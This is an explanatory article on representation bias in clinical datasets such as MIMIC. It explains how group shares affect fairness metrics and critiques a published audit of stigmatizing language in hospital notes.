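# Representation bias in clinical datasets and its effect on fairness audits

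## What is representation bias, and what does a fairness audit of medical records measure?

Representation bias is a mismatch between the make-up of a dataset and that of the population it is meant to represent. In medicine, the datasets are mostly hospital records, which researchers reuse to study how clinicians treat patients and to train models that predict outcomes such as death in hospital. A fairness audit compares how different groups of people fare, either in the records or in a model's predictions. The groups are usually racial, but comparisons by sex, age and type of insurance are also common. Many clinical datasets hold far more records of White patients than of anyone else, so an auditor has to find out whether a gap between groups reflects the care, the model, or the mix of patients in the data.

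### Over-represented compared with whom?

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, say that representation bias occurs when the sample used to develop a model under-represents some part of the population and the model then works poorly for some of the people it is used on. They list three ways this can happen. Developers may define the wrong population. Records that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. Sampling may be uneven, as when only seriously ill patients have test results but the model is meant to cover all adults. A group may also be small. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, even a perfect sample of those adults contains few of them, so a model has less data about them to learn from.

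The pregnancy case is awkward because its sample matches its population exactly. In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) criticize the literature's inconsistent terminology and distinguish sample size bias (right proportions, too few people) from underrepresentation bias (wrong proportions). Audits need this distinction because a dataset can have either problem alone, and the remedies differ. "Representation bias" is the better name for wrong proportions.

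Selection bias, a related and older statistical term, is distortion that arises when traits related to what the researcher measures affect who enters the data. If doctors are more likely to test sicker patients, the tested patients will be sicker on average than the adults they represent, whatever their racial mix.

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) find that "representative" has no single precise meaning. People use it for a typical case, for a sample whose proportions match the population's, and for broad coverage or inclusiveness. "Over-representation" relies on the proportionate sense, so it has meaning only relative to a stated target population, the people about whom the audit's conclusion should hold. A group is over-represented when its share of the data exceeds its share of that population.

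### The MIMIC databases

Much of the research on fairness in hospital data uses records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, or MIMIC, is a family of databases built from those records, free to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Developers have built thousands of models on MIMIC, according to *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022), so quirks in its data affect many models.

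*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that most of the older studies use. This version covers 38,597 adults who entered intensive care between 2001 and 2012, with a median age of 65.8. Roughly one in nine of their hospital admissions ended in death. Each admission has, on average, several thousand charted observations and several hundred laboratory results, plus drugs, diagnosis codes and staff notes.

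The successor, MIMIC-IV, starts in 2008 and adds patients from the emergency department. Its notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues removed the social history section from the summaries to protect privacy (*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, 2023), so an audit of the notes' language can't examine that section. The current release runs to 2022 and holds 364,627 people (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Of these, 223,452 stayed in the hospital at least once, and the rest came only to the emergency department.

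The papers that introduced the two databases tabulate age, sex and deaths but not race, so users have had to count patients by race themselves. *MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an adult MIMIC-III cohort that is 71.2% White, 7.6% Black, 2.4% Asian, 3.5% other and 15.2% unknown. Röösli and colleagues applied different inclusion rules and found almost the same proportions among 18,094 adults: 12,851 White patients (71.0%), 1,480 Black (8.2%), 568 Hispanic (3.1%), 437 Asian (2.4%) and 15.2% listed as "other".

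*Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm* (Kakadiaris, 2024) reports a White share of 67.2% for MIMIC-IV. Based on the counts in Brown University's *Dataset Demographics*, 65.8% of hospitalised patients in the newest release are White and 13.0% are Black.

The mix of patients also depends on which part of the hospital a researcher studies. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, analysed 160,016 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV. White patients made 59.7% of all visits, 78.5% of those that ended in admission and 51.9% of those that ended in discharge. For Black patients the figures were 26.2%, 12.1% and 32.1%. An audit of inpatients and an audit of emergency visits therefore cover quite different groups of patients at the same hospital, and researchers' exclusion rules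 can shift the mix again.

Comparing these shares with official population figures requires checking how each source counts Hispanic people. The hospital stores race and ethnicity in a single field, as Lett and colleagues note for MIMIC-IV, so a patient whom staff record as Hispanic does not also count as White or Black. The Boston Planning Department and USAFacts' *Semiquincentennial snapshot* also count Hispanic people as their own group. Other tables treat Hispanic origin as a separate question from race and count White Hispanic people as White. These include the Census Bureau's *United States* page and two tables of census counts from the Institute for Asian American Studies, *Population by Race and Latino Origin in Boston, 2020* and *Population by Race and Latino Origin in Massachusetts, 2020*.

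| People counted | White | Black | Asian (some rows include Pacific Islanders) | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III adult cohort, 2001–2012 | 71.2% | 7.6% | 2.4% | Separate |
| MIMIC-IV hospitalised patients, 2008–2022 | 65.8% | 13.0% | 4.7% | Separate |
| Boston, 2010 | 53.9% | 24.4% | 8.9% | Within each race |
| Boston, 2025 | 45.2% | 18.4% | 11.8% | Separate |
| Massachusetts, 2010 | 80.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% | Within each race |
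| United States, 2024 | 57.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% | Separate |
| United States, 2025 | 72.3% | 13.5% | 6.9% | Within each race |

The White share of MIMIC-III is 71.2% (top row). White patients are clearly over-represented compared with Boston's 2010 population and under-represented compared with that of Massachusetts, though the gap with Massachusetts is smaller than the table suggests because the state's 80.4% includes White Hispanic residents. The comparison with the United States depends on who is counted as White, since 71.2% is close to one national figure, 72.3%, and far above the other, 57.5%. The 57.5% figure is the fairer comparison because it leaves Hispanic people out of the White count, as the hospital does.

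Salarian and colleagues measure such gaps with the logarithm of the ratio of two shares, which is zero when the shares match, positive when a group is overrepresented and negative when it is underrepresented. They use it to compare synthetic records with real ones, but it works equally well for comparing a dataset with a population. With natural logarithms, the value for Black patients in MIMIC-III is ln(7.6/24.4) = −1.17 against Boston in 2010 and ln(7.6/6.6) = +0.14 against Massachusetts. Black patients' share of the dataset is therefore less than a third of Black residents' share of Boston's population, but slightly more than their share of the state's.

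If the auditor drops patients of unknown race, the White share of the cohort rises from 71.2% to 84% (71.2 divided by 84.8), which is above even the Massachusetts figure. It is also unclear whether any of these populations is the right comparison. A large referral hospital presumably draws patients from well beyond its city, and a census counts children and healthy adults, who seldom need intensive care.

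### Auditing the records and auditing a model

An audit of medical records examines what clinicians did or wrote, including who got a test or a drug and whose notes express doubt about the patient's account. This doesn't require a model. An audit of a model compares its predictions for each group of patients with what later happened to them.

Kakadiaris audited both the MIMIC-IV records and a model trained on them. In the records, Black patients appeared to get fewer laboratory tests and drugs than other groups during their first 24 hours in intensive care, while Pacific Islander patients got more of both. The averages alone cannot show whether this reflects worse care or differences in how ill the patients were on arrival. The model predicted stays of four days or longer. Its results by race are hard to use because the paper describes a substantial difference between White and Black patients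 in the share of long stays correctly predicted, yet gives the same figure, 0.57, for both.

Model audits have their own weakness because they usually treat another record as the truth. Suresh and Guttag point out that "diagnosed with condition X" often stands in for "has condition X". If clinicians miss a disease more often in one group, a model that repeats their misses will score well on that group. More data does not fix this problem. In one of Suresh and Guttag's examples, a heart-attack model performs poorly for women because it has too few records of women who had heart attacks, and adding such records improves it. In another, adding women to a hiring model's data does not help because the human ratings it learns from are skewed.

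Skew in the training data and skew in the test data have different effects. A model learns from the training data, and its developer holds back the test data to check how well it learned. If the training data contain few Black patients, the model may work less well for Black patients. If only the test data contain few, the model is unchanged, but the auditor knows less about how well it works for them, and its overall score mostly reflects its performance on everyone else. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) classify a test set that fails to represent the eventual users separately, as evaluation bias.

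The two kinds of skew tend to occur together because researchers often split one dataset at random into training and test sets. Kakadiaris trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%. Röösli and colleagues' cohort included 437 Asian patients, so the same split would leave about 87 of them for testing.

Auditors commonly correct a skewed test set by weighting or subsampling its records. Weighting counts some records more than others so that the data match a stated population. Subsampling draws a smaller set of records, often the same number from each group. Using either method on test data does not change what the model has learned.

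### From counts to rates

Suppose a model flags hospital patients who are likely to deteriorate, and an auditor has 120 invented patients in two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, flagged | 16 | 3 |
| Deteriorated, not flagged | 4 | 2 |
| Did not deteriorate, flagged | 8 | 3 |
| Did not deteriorate, not flagged | 72 | 12 |
| All patients | 100 | 20 |

A group rate is the share of a group's members to whom something happens. For example, if a model flags 24 of 100 patients in group A and 6 of 20 in group B, the group rates are 24% and 30%. An audit of medical records calculates the share of patients in each group who were diagnosed late or whose records contain a hostile phrase.

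Sensitivity, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 16/20, or 80%, in group A and 3/5, or 60%, in group B. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. It is 8/80, or 10%, in group A and 3/15, or 20%, in group B. Zhioua and colleagues write Y for the outcome, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group. In their notation, sensitivity is the average of Ŷ among people with Y = 1 and A = a, and the false-positive rate is the average among those with Y = 0 and A = a.

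An auditor can compare two groups by subtracting their rates, which gives a gap in sensitivity of 20 percentage points, or by dividing them. The parity ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the reference group, the baseline for comparison. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment on that measure. With group A as reference, the ratio is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for sensitivity, 2.0 for false positives and 1.25 for flags of any kind. With group B as reference, the ratio for sensitivity is 1.33.

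Two other measures use the model's risk scores instead of its flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than guessing, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for example if it predicts half of each patient's true risk.

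The model of hospital deaths that Röösli and colleagues tested on MIMIC-III did well on some measures and poorly on another. Its AUROC was 0.861, which seems strong, and its average predicted risk was 10.4%, slightly below the 11.6% of stays that ended in death. But at the cutoff used, its sensitivity was only about 25%, meaning it missed about three in four deaths.

A model usually cannot perform well for every group on every measure. Lett and colleagues explain that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a model's scores cannot have the same meaning in both groups if its error rates are also the same in both.

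### How a group comes to be "privileged" or "disadvantaged"

In a fairness audit, the auditor picks an event, decides whether it is good or bad for the patient, and compares how often it occurs in each group. Based on that comparison, the group that fares better is labelled privileged on that measure and the group that fares worse is labelled disadvantaged. Software can do the arithmetic, but the auditor still has to decide which measure matters. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) describes one such toolkit, Aequitas, which tests a model on several fairness measures across subgroups.

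The table of invented patients correctly supports different verdicts depending on that decision. If the auditor compares sensitivity, group B is disadvantaged, because the model misses 40% of its deteriorating patients and 20% of group A's. If each flag brings an extra visit from a nurse and the auditor counts those visits, group B is privileged, with 30 visits per hundred patients against 24 for group A. If the auditor is concerned about needless tests after false alarms, group B is disadvantaged again.

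There can be clinical reasons to prefer one measure over the rest. Lett and colleagues trained some of their models to reduce the rate of missed admissions in whichever group had the highest rate, on the assumption that wrongly sending a patient home can do more harm than wrongly admitting one. They also looked at intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes together, such as Black women. A model can look fair by race and by gender but still be unfair to one of these groups.

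Real audits produce the same conflicts as the invented table. Röösli and colleagues retrained the hospital-death model on records from Stanford, a second health system. Black patients then had by far the worst AUROC of any ethnic group, but also the closest match between average predicted risk and actual deaths. An auditor who had checked only average risk would have named Black patients as the privileged group. Both results are rough because the Stanford data included only 329 Black patients.

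## How did one audit of hospital notes name two different groups as worst treated?

In *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023) searched MIMIC-III notes for words that cast doubt on patients or stigmatize them. Using all the records, they found White patients worst treated and Asian patients best. When they repeated the test with 500 records from each group, they found Black women worst treated and Asian men best. They used the same measure both times, whereas Röösli and colleagues reached conflicting verdicts about Black patients because they used two measures.

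### Which words the audit counted

Testimonial injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, means giving a speaker less credibility because of prejudice. A clinician who writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain may lead later readers of the note to doubt the patient. Such words can also affect models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, trained a model to predict deaths from MIMIC-III notes, then removed stigmatizing words from its training data. With notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care, the gap in F1 score between Black and White patients fell from 2.97 percentage points to 0.05. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct.

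Andrews and colleagues looked for four kinds of words. The last column below adds up the word totals in their appendix.

| Kind of word | Examples | What it may convey | Share of all words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | "complains", "says" | The writer reports a statement without endorsing it | 15% |
| Judgmental | "claims", "insists" | The writer doubts the patient | 9% |
| Negative | "combative", "exaggerate" | The writer rejects or disagrees with the patient | 1% |
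| Stigmatizing | "user", "faking" | The writer applies a stereotype | 75% |

The evidential and judgmental words came from a 2021 study led by Mary Catherine Beach of Johns Hopkins University. The stigmatizing words, which make up most of the total, came from *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (2022) by Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, who compiled them largely from language guidelines on diabetes and drug use. The search matched exact phrases and ignored context. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that a listed word may appear in a note without casting doubt on anyone, so they did not treat a single occurrence as an injustice.

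### The cutoff and the three fairness tests

The audit compared eight groups: Asian, Black, Latino and White patients, each split into men and women. It excluded patients of unknown, mixed or "other" race, as well as 9 Caribbean and 38 Middle Eastern patients. It also excluded patients whose recorded diagnosis was "newborn", but kept newborns with any other diagnosis.

Patients who stay longer collect more notes, so the audit divided each patient's word count by their number of records. For example, a patient with 8 evidential words in 4 records scores 2, and one with 8 in 16 records scores 0.5. For each kind of word, the audit set the cutoff at 10% of the highest score of any patient. If the highest score is 15, the cutoff is 1.5, so the patient who scores 2 counts as having experienced testimonial injustice and the patient who scores 0.5 does not. The paper calls the 10% figure arbitrary.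 The method also lets one patient with an extreme score set the cutoff for everyone else.

The group rate is the share of a group's patients above the cutoff. Andrews and colleagues tested for fairness in three ways.

- **Demographic parity:** One group's rate divided by another's must be above 0.8. The authors applied this test to race alone and to gender alone.
- **Differential fairness:** The same kind of ratio must lie between e^−0.01 and e^0.01, or about 0.99 and 1.01. The authors applied this test to the eight groups.
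- **Subgroup fairness:** This test multiplies a group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of patients. The authors set the limit at 95% of the largest such product for each kind of word, again using the eight groups.

The first two tests differ so much that rates of 20% and 21%, a ratio of 0.95, pass demographic parity but fail differential fairness.

The audit found no violations of demographic parity by race or by gender. Its eight groups form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on four kinds of words gives 112 comparisons. The audit found violations of differential fairness in 110 of these and of subgroup fairness in 69. The text lists three comparisons that passed differential fairness, but with 110 violations only two could have passed. It is also unclear how there could be 112 comparisons for subgroup fairness, because its formula compares each group with all patients, which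 gives 32 results.

Andrews and colleagues conclude that an audit has to look at race and gender together to see the injustice.

### The ranking before and after sampling

When the audit applied differential fairness to all the records, White men and White women were the least privileged groups. Black women came next, and Black men fared better than Black women. Asian men and women were the most privileged.

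The paper suggests that this "may be due to" the much larger number of White patients' records, but does not explain how. A larger group does not have a higher rate just because it is larger. If 10% of White patients are above the cutoff, the rate is 10% whether there are 500 of them or 35,000. A sum, however, grows with every patient added.

The appendix makes it possible to compare the two. For each group, it gives the sum of the patients' words per record. Dividing that sum by the number of patients in the group gives an average per patient.

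| Group | Patients listed | Word total | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 20,317 | 9,299 | 0.458 |
| White women | 15,399 | 7,204 | 0.468 |
| Black women | 2,522 | 1,259 | 0.499 |
| Black men | 2,041 | 983 | 0.482 |
| Latino men | 1,041 | 485 | 0.466 |
| Latina women | 662 | 307 | 0.464 |
| Asian men | 690 | 261 | 0.378 |
| Asian women | 512 | 212 | 0.413 |

White men have more than seven times the word total of Black women, but a lower average. White patients rank worst and Asian patients best by total, as in the audit of all the records. Black women rank worst and Asian men best by average, as in the audit of 500 records per group.

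The match with the totals also holds in detail. For each of the four kinds of words, White men have the highest total, followed by White women, Black women and Black men. This fits the paper's statement that Black women came next after White patients for every kind of word. The comparisons that passed differential fairness also fit the totals. One compared Asian men with Asian women on evidential words, where their totals are 8% apart and their averages 32% apart.

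This calculation from published figures does not prove that the audit's ratios were calculated from totals. The paper does not say so, and its printed formula uses probabilities. The totals also do not reproduce the result exactly, because an 8% gap should have failed a 1% test. The paper mentions a linear regression as part of this test but does not list its inputs, so readers cannot recalculate the ratios. Still, something related to group size probably affected the first ranking, because the averages do not explain why both White groups were placed last.

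The paper's appendix also conflicts with the main text's ranking, which places White men among the least privileged. After plotting how the words per record were distributed among patients, the authors conclude in the appendix that Asian and White men were consistently the most privileged.

The results for each kind of word are less clear-cut than either overall ranking. The table shows which group fared worst in the two analyses where White patients did not rank last, and which group has the highest average.

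| Kind of word | Subgroup fairness, all records | Highest average per patient | Differential fairness, 500 records per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Latina women | Latina women | Latina women |
| Judgmental | Black men | Black men | Black women |
| Negative | Latino men | Latino men | Black women |
| Stigmatizing | Black women | Black women | Latino men |

The averages agree with the subgroup fairness analysis on all four kinds of words, even though that analysis used all the records. They agree with the sampled analysis on only one. In the sampled analysis, Black women came out worst on two of the four kinds of words, including the negative words, which make up 1% of the total. The paper does not report repeating the draw, so some of these rankings may be due to chance.

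### Did combining race and gender reveal the injustice?

The averages also cast doubt on the audit's main conclusion. The audit never applied the 0.8 test to the eight groups, or the 1% test to race or gender alone. The jump from no violations to 110 could therefore come from the finer groups, the stricter test, or both.

Applying both tests to the eight averages helps to separate these explanations. Only 2 of the 28 pairs of groups fail the 0.8 test: Asian men compared with Black women, and Asian men compared with Black men. Under the 1% test, 25 pairs fail. The overall comparison between women and men also fails the 1% test, with averages of 0.470 and 0.458, a ratio of 0.97.

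These are averages for all the words, whereas the audit tested the share of patients above a cutoff, so the numbers of failures may not match. Still, judging by these averages, the strict tolerance seems to have produced most of the 110 violations. A gap of just over 1% can also easily arise by chance in groups of a few hundred patients. Andrews and colleagues list both the tighter range and the combination of race and gender as reasons why differential fairness found more violations.

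### Problems with the published counts

The averages depend on patient counts, and the paper's counts disagree. The eight groups in its table add up to 43,184 patients, but the text says that 32,864 remained after cleaning. One possible explanation is that the authors combined records by patient, gender, race and diagnosis, so a person admitted with two different diagnoses might appear twice. If some groups had more repeat admissions than others, counting each person once would change the groups' averages by different amounts and could change their order.

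The follow-up study, *See Me, Believe Me* (Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva, 2026), has a second problem. It also uses MIMIC-III, and its counts for White, Black and Asian men and women match the first paper's exactly. But it lists 164 Latina women and 241 Latino men, compared with 662 and 1,041 in the first paper, and does not explain the difference. Latino patients make up 3.9% of the total in the first paper and 1.0% in the follow-up. The first paper's figures look more plausible because 3.9% is close to the 3.7% in Röösli and colleagues' cohort after removing patients listed as "other".

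The averages depend heavily on the choice of patient counts. Dividing the first paper's word totals by the follow-up's patient counts would give Latino patients an average of almost 2 words per record, about four times that of any other group. Latino patients would then rank as the worst treated, purely because their total was divided by a smaller number.

The appendix also has an unexplained column of total records, which adds up to about 10.9 million. MIMIC-III has far fewer notes. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) analysed 1,851,281 of them and excluded 231,899, about 2.1 million in total. Black patients account for 30% of the records in the audit's column, but only 11% of the notes from the same four racial groups in Markowitz's data. If the audit divided each patient's word count by these inflated record numbers, its scores for Black patients would be too low.

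The follow-up's breakdown by age shows that 7,751 of its 41,886 patients were aged 15 or under. Since the counts for White, Black and Asian patients are identical in the two papers, the first audit presumably included almost as many children. Babies and young children say little that a clinician could doubt, although a note may cast doubt on their parents. Including children probably lowers the averages for every group, but it should have little effect on the ranking because they make up between 16% and 20% of each group.

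### What the follow-up changed

The follow-up study again calculated each patient's average number of listed words per record, but it replaced the cutoff of 10% of the maximum. For each kind of word, it counted patients in the top tenth as having a high score. A patient with a high score for any of the four kinds counted as having experienced testimonial injustice. The new cutoff is more stable because one extreme patient can hardly change it.

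The authors also expanded the word list with word stems and synonyms. They then checked how often the matched words followed a negation such as "did not", which can reverse a word's meaning and which simple word matching misses. Of about 9.35 million matches, only 0.38% did. The remaining matches didn't necessarily express doubt, since a clinician can write "says" or "user" in a neutral sentence.

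To find which traits might lead to these words, the follow-up used causal discovery, a set of methods that infer possible cause-and-effect links from statistical dependence. The resulting diagram directly linked race to judgmental and stigmatizing words, age to judgmental and evidential words, and gender to negative words. The direct link from race to stigmatizing words remained after the authors added insurance, marital status and religion. These links are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be, because they depend on the method's assumptions and on which traits the database records.

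The follow-up can't show which of the first audit's rankings was right, because it combined Black and Latino patients into one category and White and Asian patients into another. Its regressions linked being Black or Latino with high scores for all four kinds of words, with coefficients from 0.445 for negative words to 0.638 for stigmatizing ones.

The regressions were between 87% and 90% accurate. Predicting a low score for everyone would be roughly as accurate, at about 90%, because only about a tenth of patients have a high score for any one kind of word. Race may shift the odds of a high score, but race, age and gender are together weak predictors of which patients will have one.

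### What larger studies of notes have found

Several other studies have compared biased language across racial groups using rates, which do not grow with the size of a group. Liu and colleagues offer the closest check on the audit, because they searched MIMIC-III for stigmatizing words from Himmelstein and colleagues' list. They found such words in 92,598 notes about White patients and 9,705 notes about Black patients, or 22.4% and 24.2% of each group's notes. White patients had the highest total, Black patients had the highest rate, and Asian patients had the lowest of both.

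The largest study is Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*. It covers 13,065,081 notes about 1.5 million patients in a health system with five hospitals in the mid-Atlantic United States. The totals again mislead. Language that undermined a patient's credibility appeared in 53,616 notes about White patients and 45,536 about Black patients, but White patients had far more notes. Dividing by the number of notes in each group gives 0.72% for White patients and 1.09% for Black patients. (The paper prints slightly higher percentages, 0.76% and 1.18%, which do not match its own note totals.)

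Beach and colleagues also took more care over what the words meant. They had reviewers label excerpts from notes and trained a language model on the results. The word "insists" would count if a note said a patient "insists" that he has stopped drinking, because it questions his honesty, but not if he "insists" on seeing a cardiologist. The team left out evidential words because clinicians often use them without expressing doubt.

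Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, included evidential words but tested them first. Of their 62 candidate terms, 33 appeared in MIMIC-III. They read samples of each and kept the 13 that expressed uncertainty about the patient's account, or attributed it to someone else, in at least 80% of cases. In 54,936 admission notes from another health system, 71% contained at least one of these terms. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42% of notes, and "claims" in only 0.27%. The terms were more common in notes about Black patients. A list that flags 71% of notes is picking up a lot of routine medical phrasing, but that alone would not explain the racial difference. They also checked words such as "the" and found no racial difference, which makes a general difference in writing style a less likely explanation.

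In *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, Walker, Love and colleagues (2025) returned to MIMIC-III with classifiers that label whole sentences. They compared rates per chart for 11,630 patients, 71.5% of whom were White.

The next table compares each group with White patients. A ratio above 1 or a positive difference means the language was more common in notes about that group. An odds ratio compares the odds that a note contains the language, and is close to a ratio of rates when the language is rare.

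| Study | Measure | Black patients | Hispanic patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Difference in share of notes with stigmatizing language | +0.67 points | +0.21 points | −1.16 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Ratio of shares of notes with a stigmatizing word | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Lee and colleagues | Adjusted odds ratio for doubt language | 1.21 | Not separate | Not separate |
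| Walker and colleagues | Ratio of stigmatizing labels per chart | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Beach and colleagues | Adjusted odds ratio for language undermining credibility | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

All five studies found more of this language in notes about Black patients than in those about White patients. The four that report on Asian patients separately found less of it. The results for Hispanic patients are mixed, and two of the differences in the table, +0.21 points and 0.99, are too small to distinguish from no difference. No study placed White patients last. This is good evidence that the first ranking in Andrews and colleagues' audit was wrong, though the studies share some data and word lists, so they are not fully independent.

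The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Beach and colleagues' odds ratio for Black patients fell from an unadjusted 1.55 to 1.29 after they accounted for age, gender, insurance, interpreter use, diagnoses of mental illness and substance use disorder, hospital department and type of clinician. Andrews and colleagues made no such adjustments, so even a correct ranking from their audit would reflect differences in illness and care as well as clinicians' attitudes.

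The racial gap also depends on the kind of language measured. Walker and colleagues found 16% more stigmatizing labels per chart for Black patients, but only 6% more words expressing doubt, a difference that was not statistically significant. Beach and colleagues found that the racial gap was larger for phrases questioning a patient's competence, such as "poor historian", than for words questioning honesty. Terms about drug-seeking were less common in notes about Black patients after adjustment. The authors suspect that clinicians avoid these terms for Black patients because they know the stereotype.

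Evidence that Black women fare worst is much weaker. In Andrews and colleagues' appendix, the average for Black women is only 4% above that for Black men. Lee and colleagues tested whether the racial gap in doubt language differed between men and women and found no sign that it did. Walker and colleagues found 25% more doubt words per chart for men than for women, contrary to earlier research. They suggest that conditions related to alcohol and drugs, which may be more common among men in intensive care, could explain the difference.

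## How does a group's share of the data enter the fairness calculation?

An event's rate within a group does not increase with the group's size, but auditors seldom use these rates alone. They compare each rate with an average, multiply it by the group's size, divide it by another group's rate, or calculate it using a cutoff set on everyone's data. Any of these steps can make the audit's result depend on the dataset's racial mix.

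### Comparing each group with the overall average

An auditor with many groups can compare each one with the overall rate instead of with the other groups. That rate is an average weighted by group size, so comparing the largest group with it mostly means comparing that group with itself.

If clinicians miss a diagnosis in 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and group A makes up 83% of the patients, the overall miss rate is 0.83 × 10% + 0.17 × 20% = 11.7%. Group A's rate is 1.7 points below the overall rate, and group B's is 8.3 points above it. If the groups were equal in size, the overall rate would be 15%, and each group's rate would be 5 points away from it.

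If group A's share is a and the two rates are r_A and r_B, the overall rate is a·r_A + (1 − a)·r_B. Subtracting this from r_A leaves:

r_A − overall rate = (1 − a)(r_A − r_B)

A group's deviation from the overall average is the true gap between the two groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data, so a large majority stays close to the average. An auditor who investigates any group more than 5 points from the average would look into group B, the minority, once the true gap passed 6 points, but would not look into group A, the majority, until it passed 29 points.

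The overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate, whichever group fares worse. If group A made up five-sixths of the patients, and clinicians missed the diagnosis in 20% of group A and 10% of group B, the overall rate would be 18.3%. Compared with that rate, group A would look almost average and group B unusually well treated, although the problem might be poor care for group A.

With two groups, changing their shares of the data changes how far each group's rate is from the overall rate, but never whether it is above or below. With three or more, a group with a middle rate can move from one side of the overall rate to the other. Suppose the rates are 10% in group A, 15% in group B and 30% in group C, where a higher rate is worse. If the groups make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the data, the overall rate is 12.5% and group B is worse off than average. If each makes up a third, the overall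 rate is 18.3% and group B is better off than average. The auditor would label group B disadvantaged in the first dataset and privileged in the second, even though each group's rate is the same in both.

Some auditors exclude a group from its own comparison. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with its complement, meaning all the patients outside it. With only two groups, this recovers the full 10-point gap whatever each group's share of the data. It does not help the group in the middle, because that group's complement still mixes patients from different groups. The patients outside group B have a rate of 12.2% in the first dataset and 20% in the second, so the verdict on group B still reverses.

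Comparing one group with all other patients combined can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. In the audit of hospital notes, White patients averaged 0.462 listed words per record and all other patients averaged 0.470, a difference of less than 2%. The other patients included Black patients, who averaged 0.491, and Asian patients, who averaged 0.394, so their differences from White patients partly cancelled out.

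### Multiplying the deviation by the group's size

Subgroup fairness, one of the three tests in that audit, deliberately includes group size in its measure. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to cover a very large number of overlapping groups. The paper describes a classifier that gives a positive label only to Black men and White women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, half of each race and half of each gender get the label, so an audit of race alone or gender alone misses that the rate is 100% in two of the combined groups and zero in the other two.

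For each group, the test multiplies the group's share of the population, α, by the absolute difference between the group's rate and the overall rate, β. The classifier passes if this product is no greater than a chosen limit, γ, for every group. In the example, each combined group has α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, so the product is 0.125, which exceeds any reasonable limit.

The test allows much larger deviations for small groups. In the audit of hospital notes, Asian men made up 1.6% of patients and White men 47%. If the rate for Asian men differed from the overall rate by 20 percentage points, the product of their share and the deviation would be 0.016 × 0.20 = 0.0032. A one-point deviation for White men would give 0.47 × 0.01 = 0.0047. With a limit of 0.004, the auditor would report the one-point deviation as a violation and pass the 20-point one.

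Multiplying the product by the number of patients converts it to a count of people. In a dataset of 43,184 patients, 0.0032 corresponds to about 138 people and 0.0047 to about 203. These are the numbers of patients whose outcomes would have to change to bring each group to the overall rate. A hospital could reasonably use this count to find where most of the excess harm falls. However, the count is a poor measure of how badly any one group fares, and it can represent a wider population only if the groups' shares there match those in the dataset.

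Kearns and colleagues define a second version of the test, which covers false positives. In it, α is the share of all people who belong to the group and do not have the outcome. They note that a version for false negatives, or missed cases, works the same way. The rarity of the outcome therefore also affects the score. In the earlier example used to define sensitivity, 25 of the 120 invented patients deteriorated and 95 did not.

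| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Product, same for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 0.0105 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.0067 |

The gap in sensitivity is twice as large, but its product is lower because fewer patients deteriorated. With one limit of 0.01 for both measures, an auditor would report the gap in false alarms but not the gap in missed patients. Many outcomes that clinical models predict, including death in hospital, are uncommon, so auditors who use a single limit will tend to overlook gaps in missed cases.

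### Why weight by size at all?

The number of possible groups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute an auditor adds, so 18 attributes give 2^18 = 262,144 groups. Many of these groups will contain only a few patients. If the true rate is 10% and a group has five members, a single event puts its observed rate at 20% and two events put it at 40%. An auditor who treated every such deviation as unfair would report many violations that are due to chance.

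Kearns and colleagues also point out that any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the group consisting of exactly the people it got wrong. An auditor therefore has to restrict the groups in some way. They argue that estimating rates from a sample requires both ignoring very small groups and tolerating small deviations, and they control both with γ. A group of ten patients in a dataset of 43,184 cannot score above about 0.0002, however far its rate is from the average.

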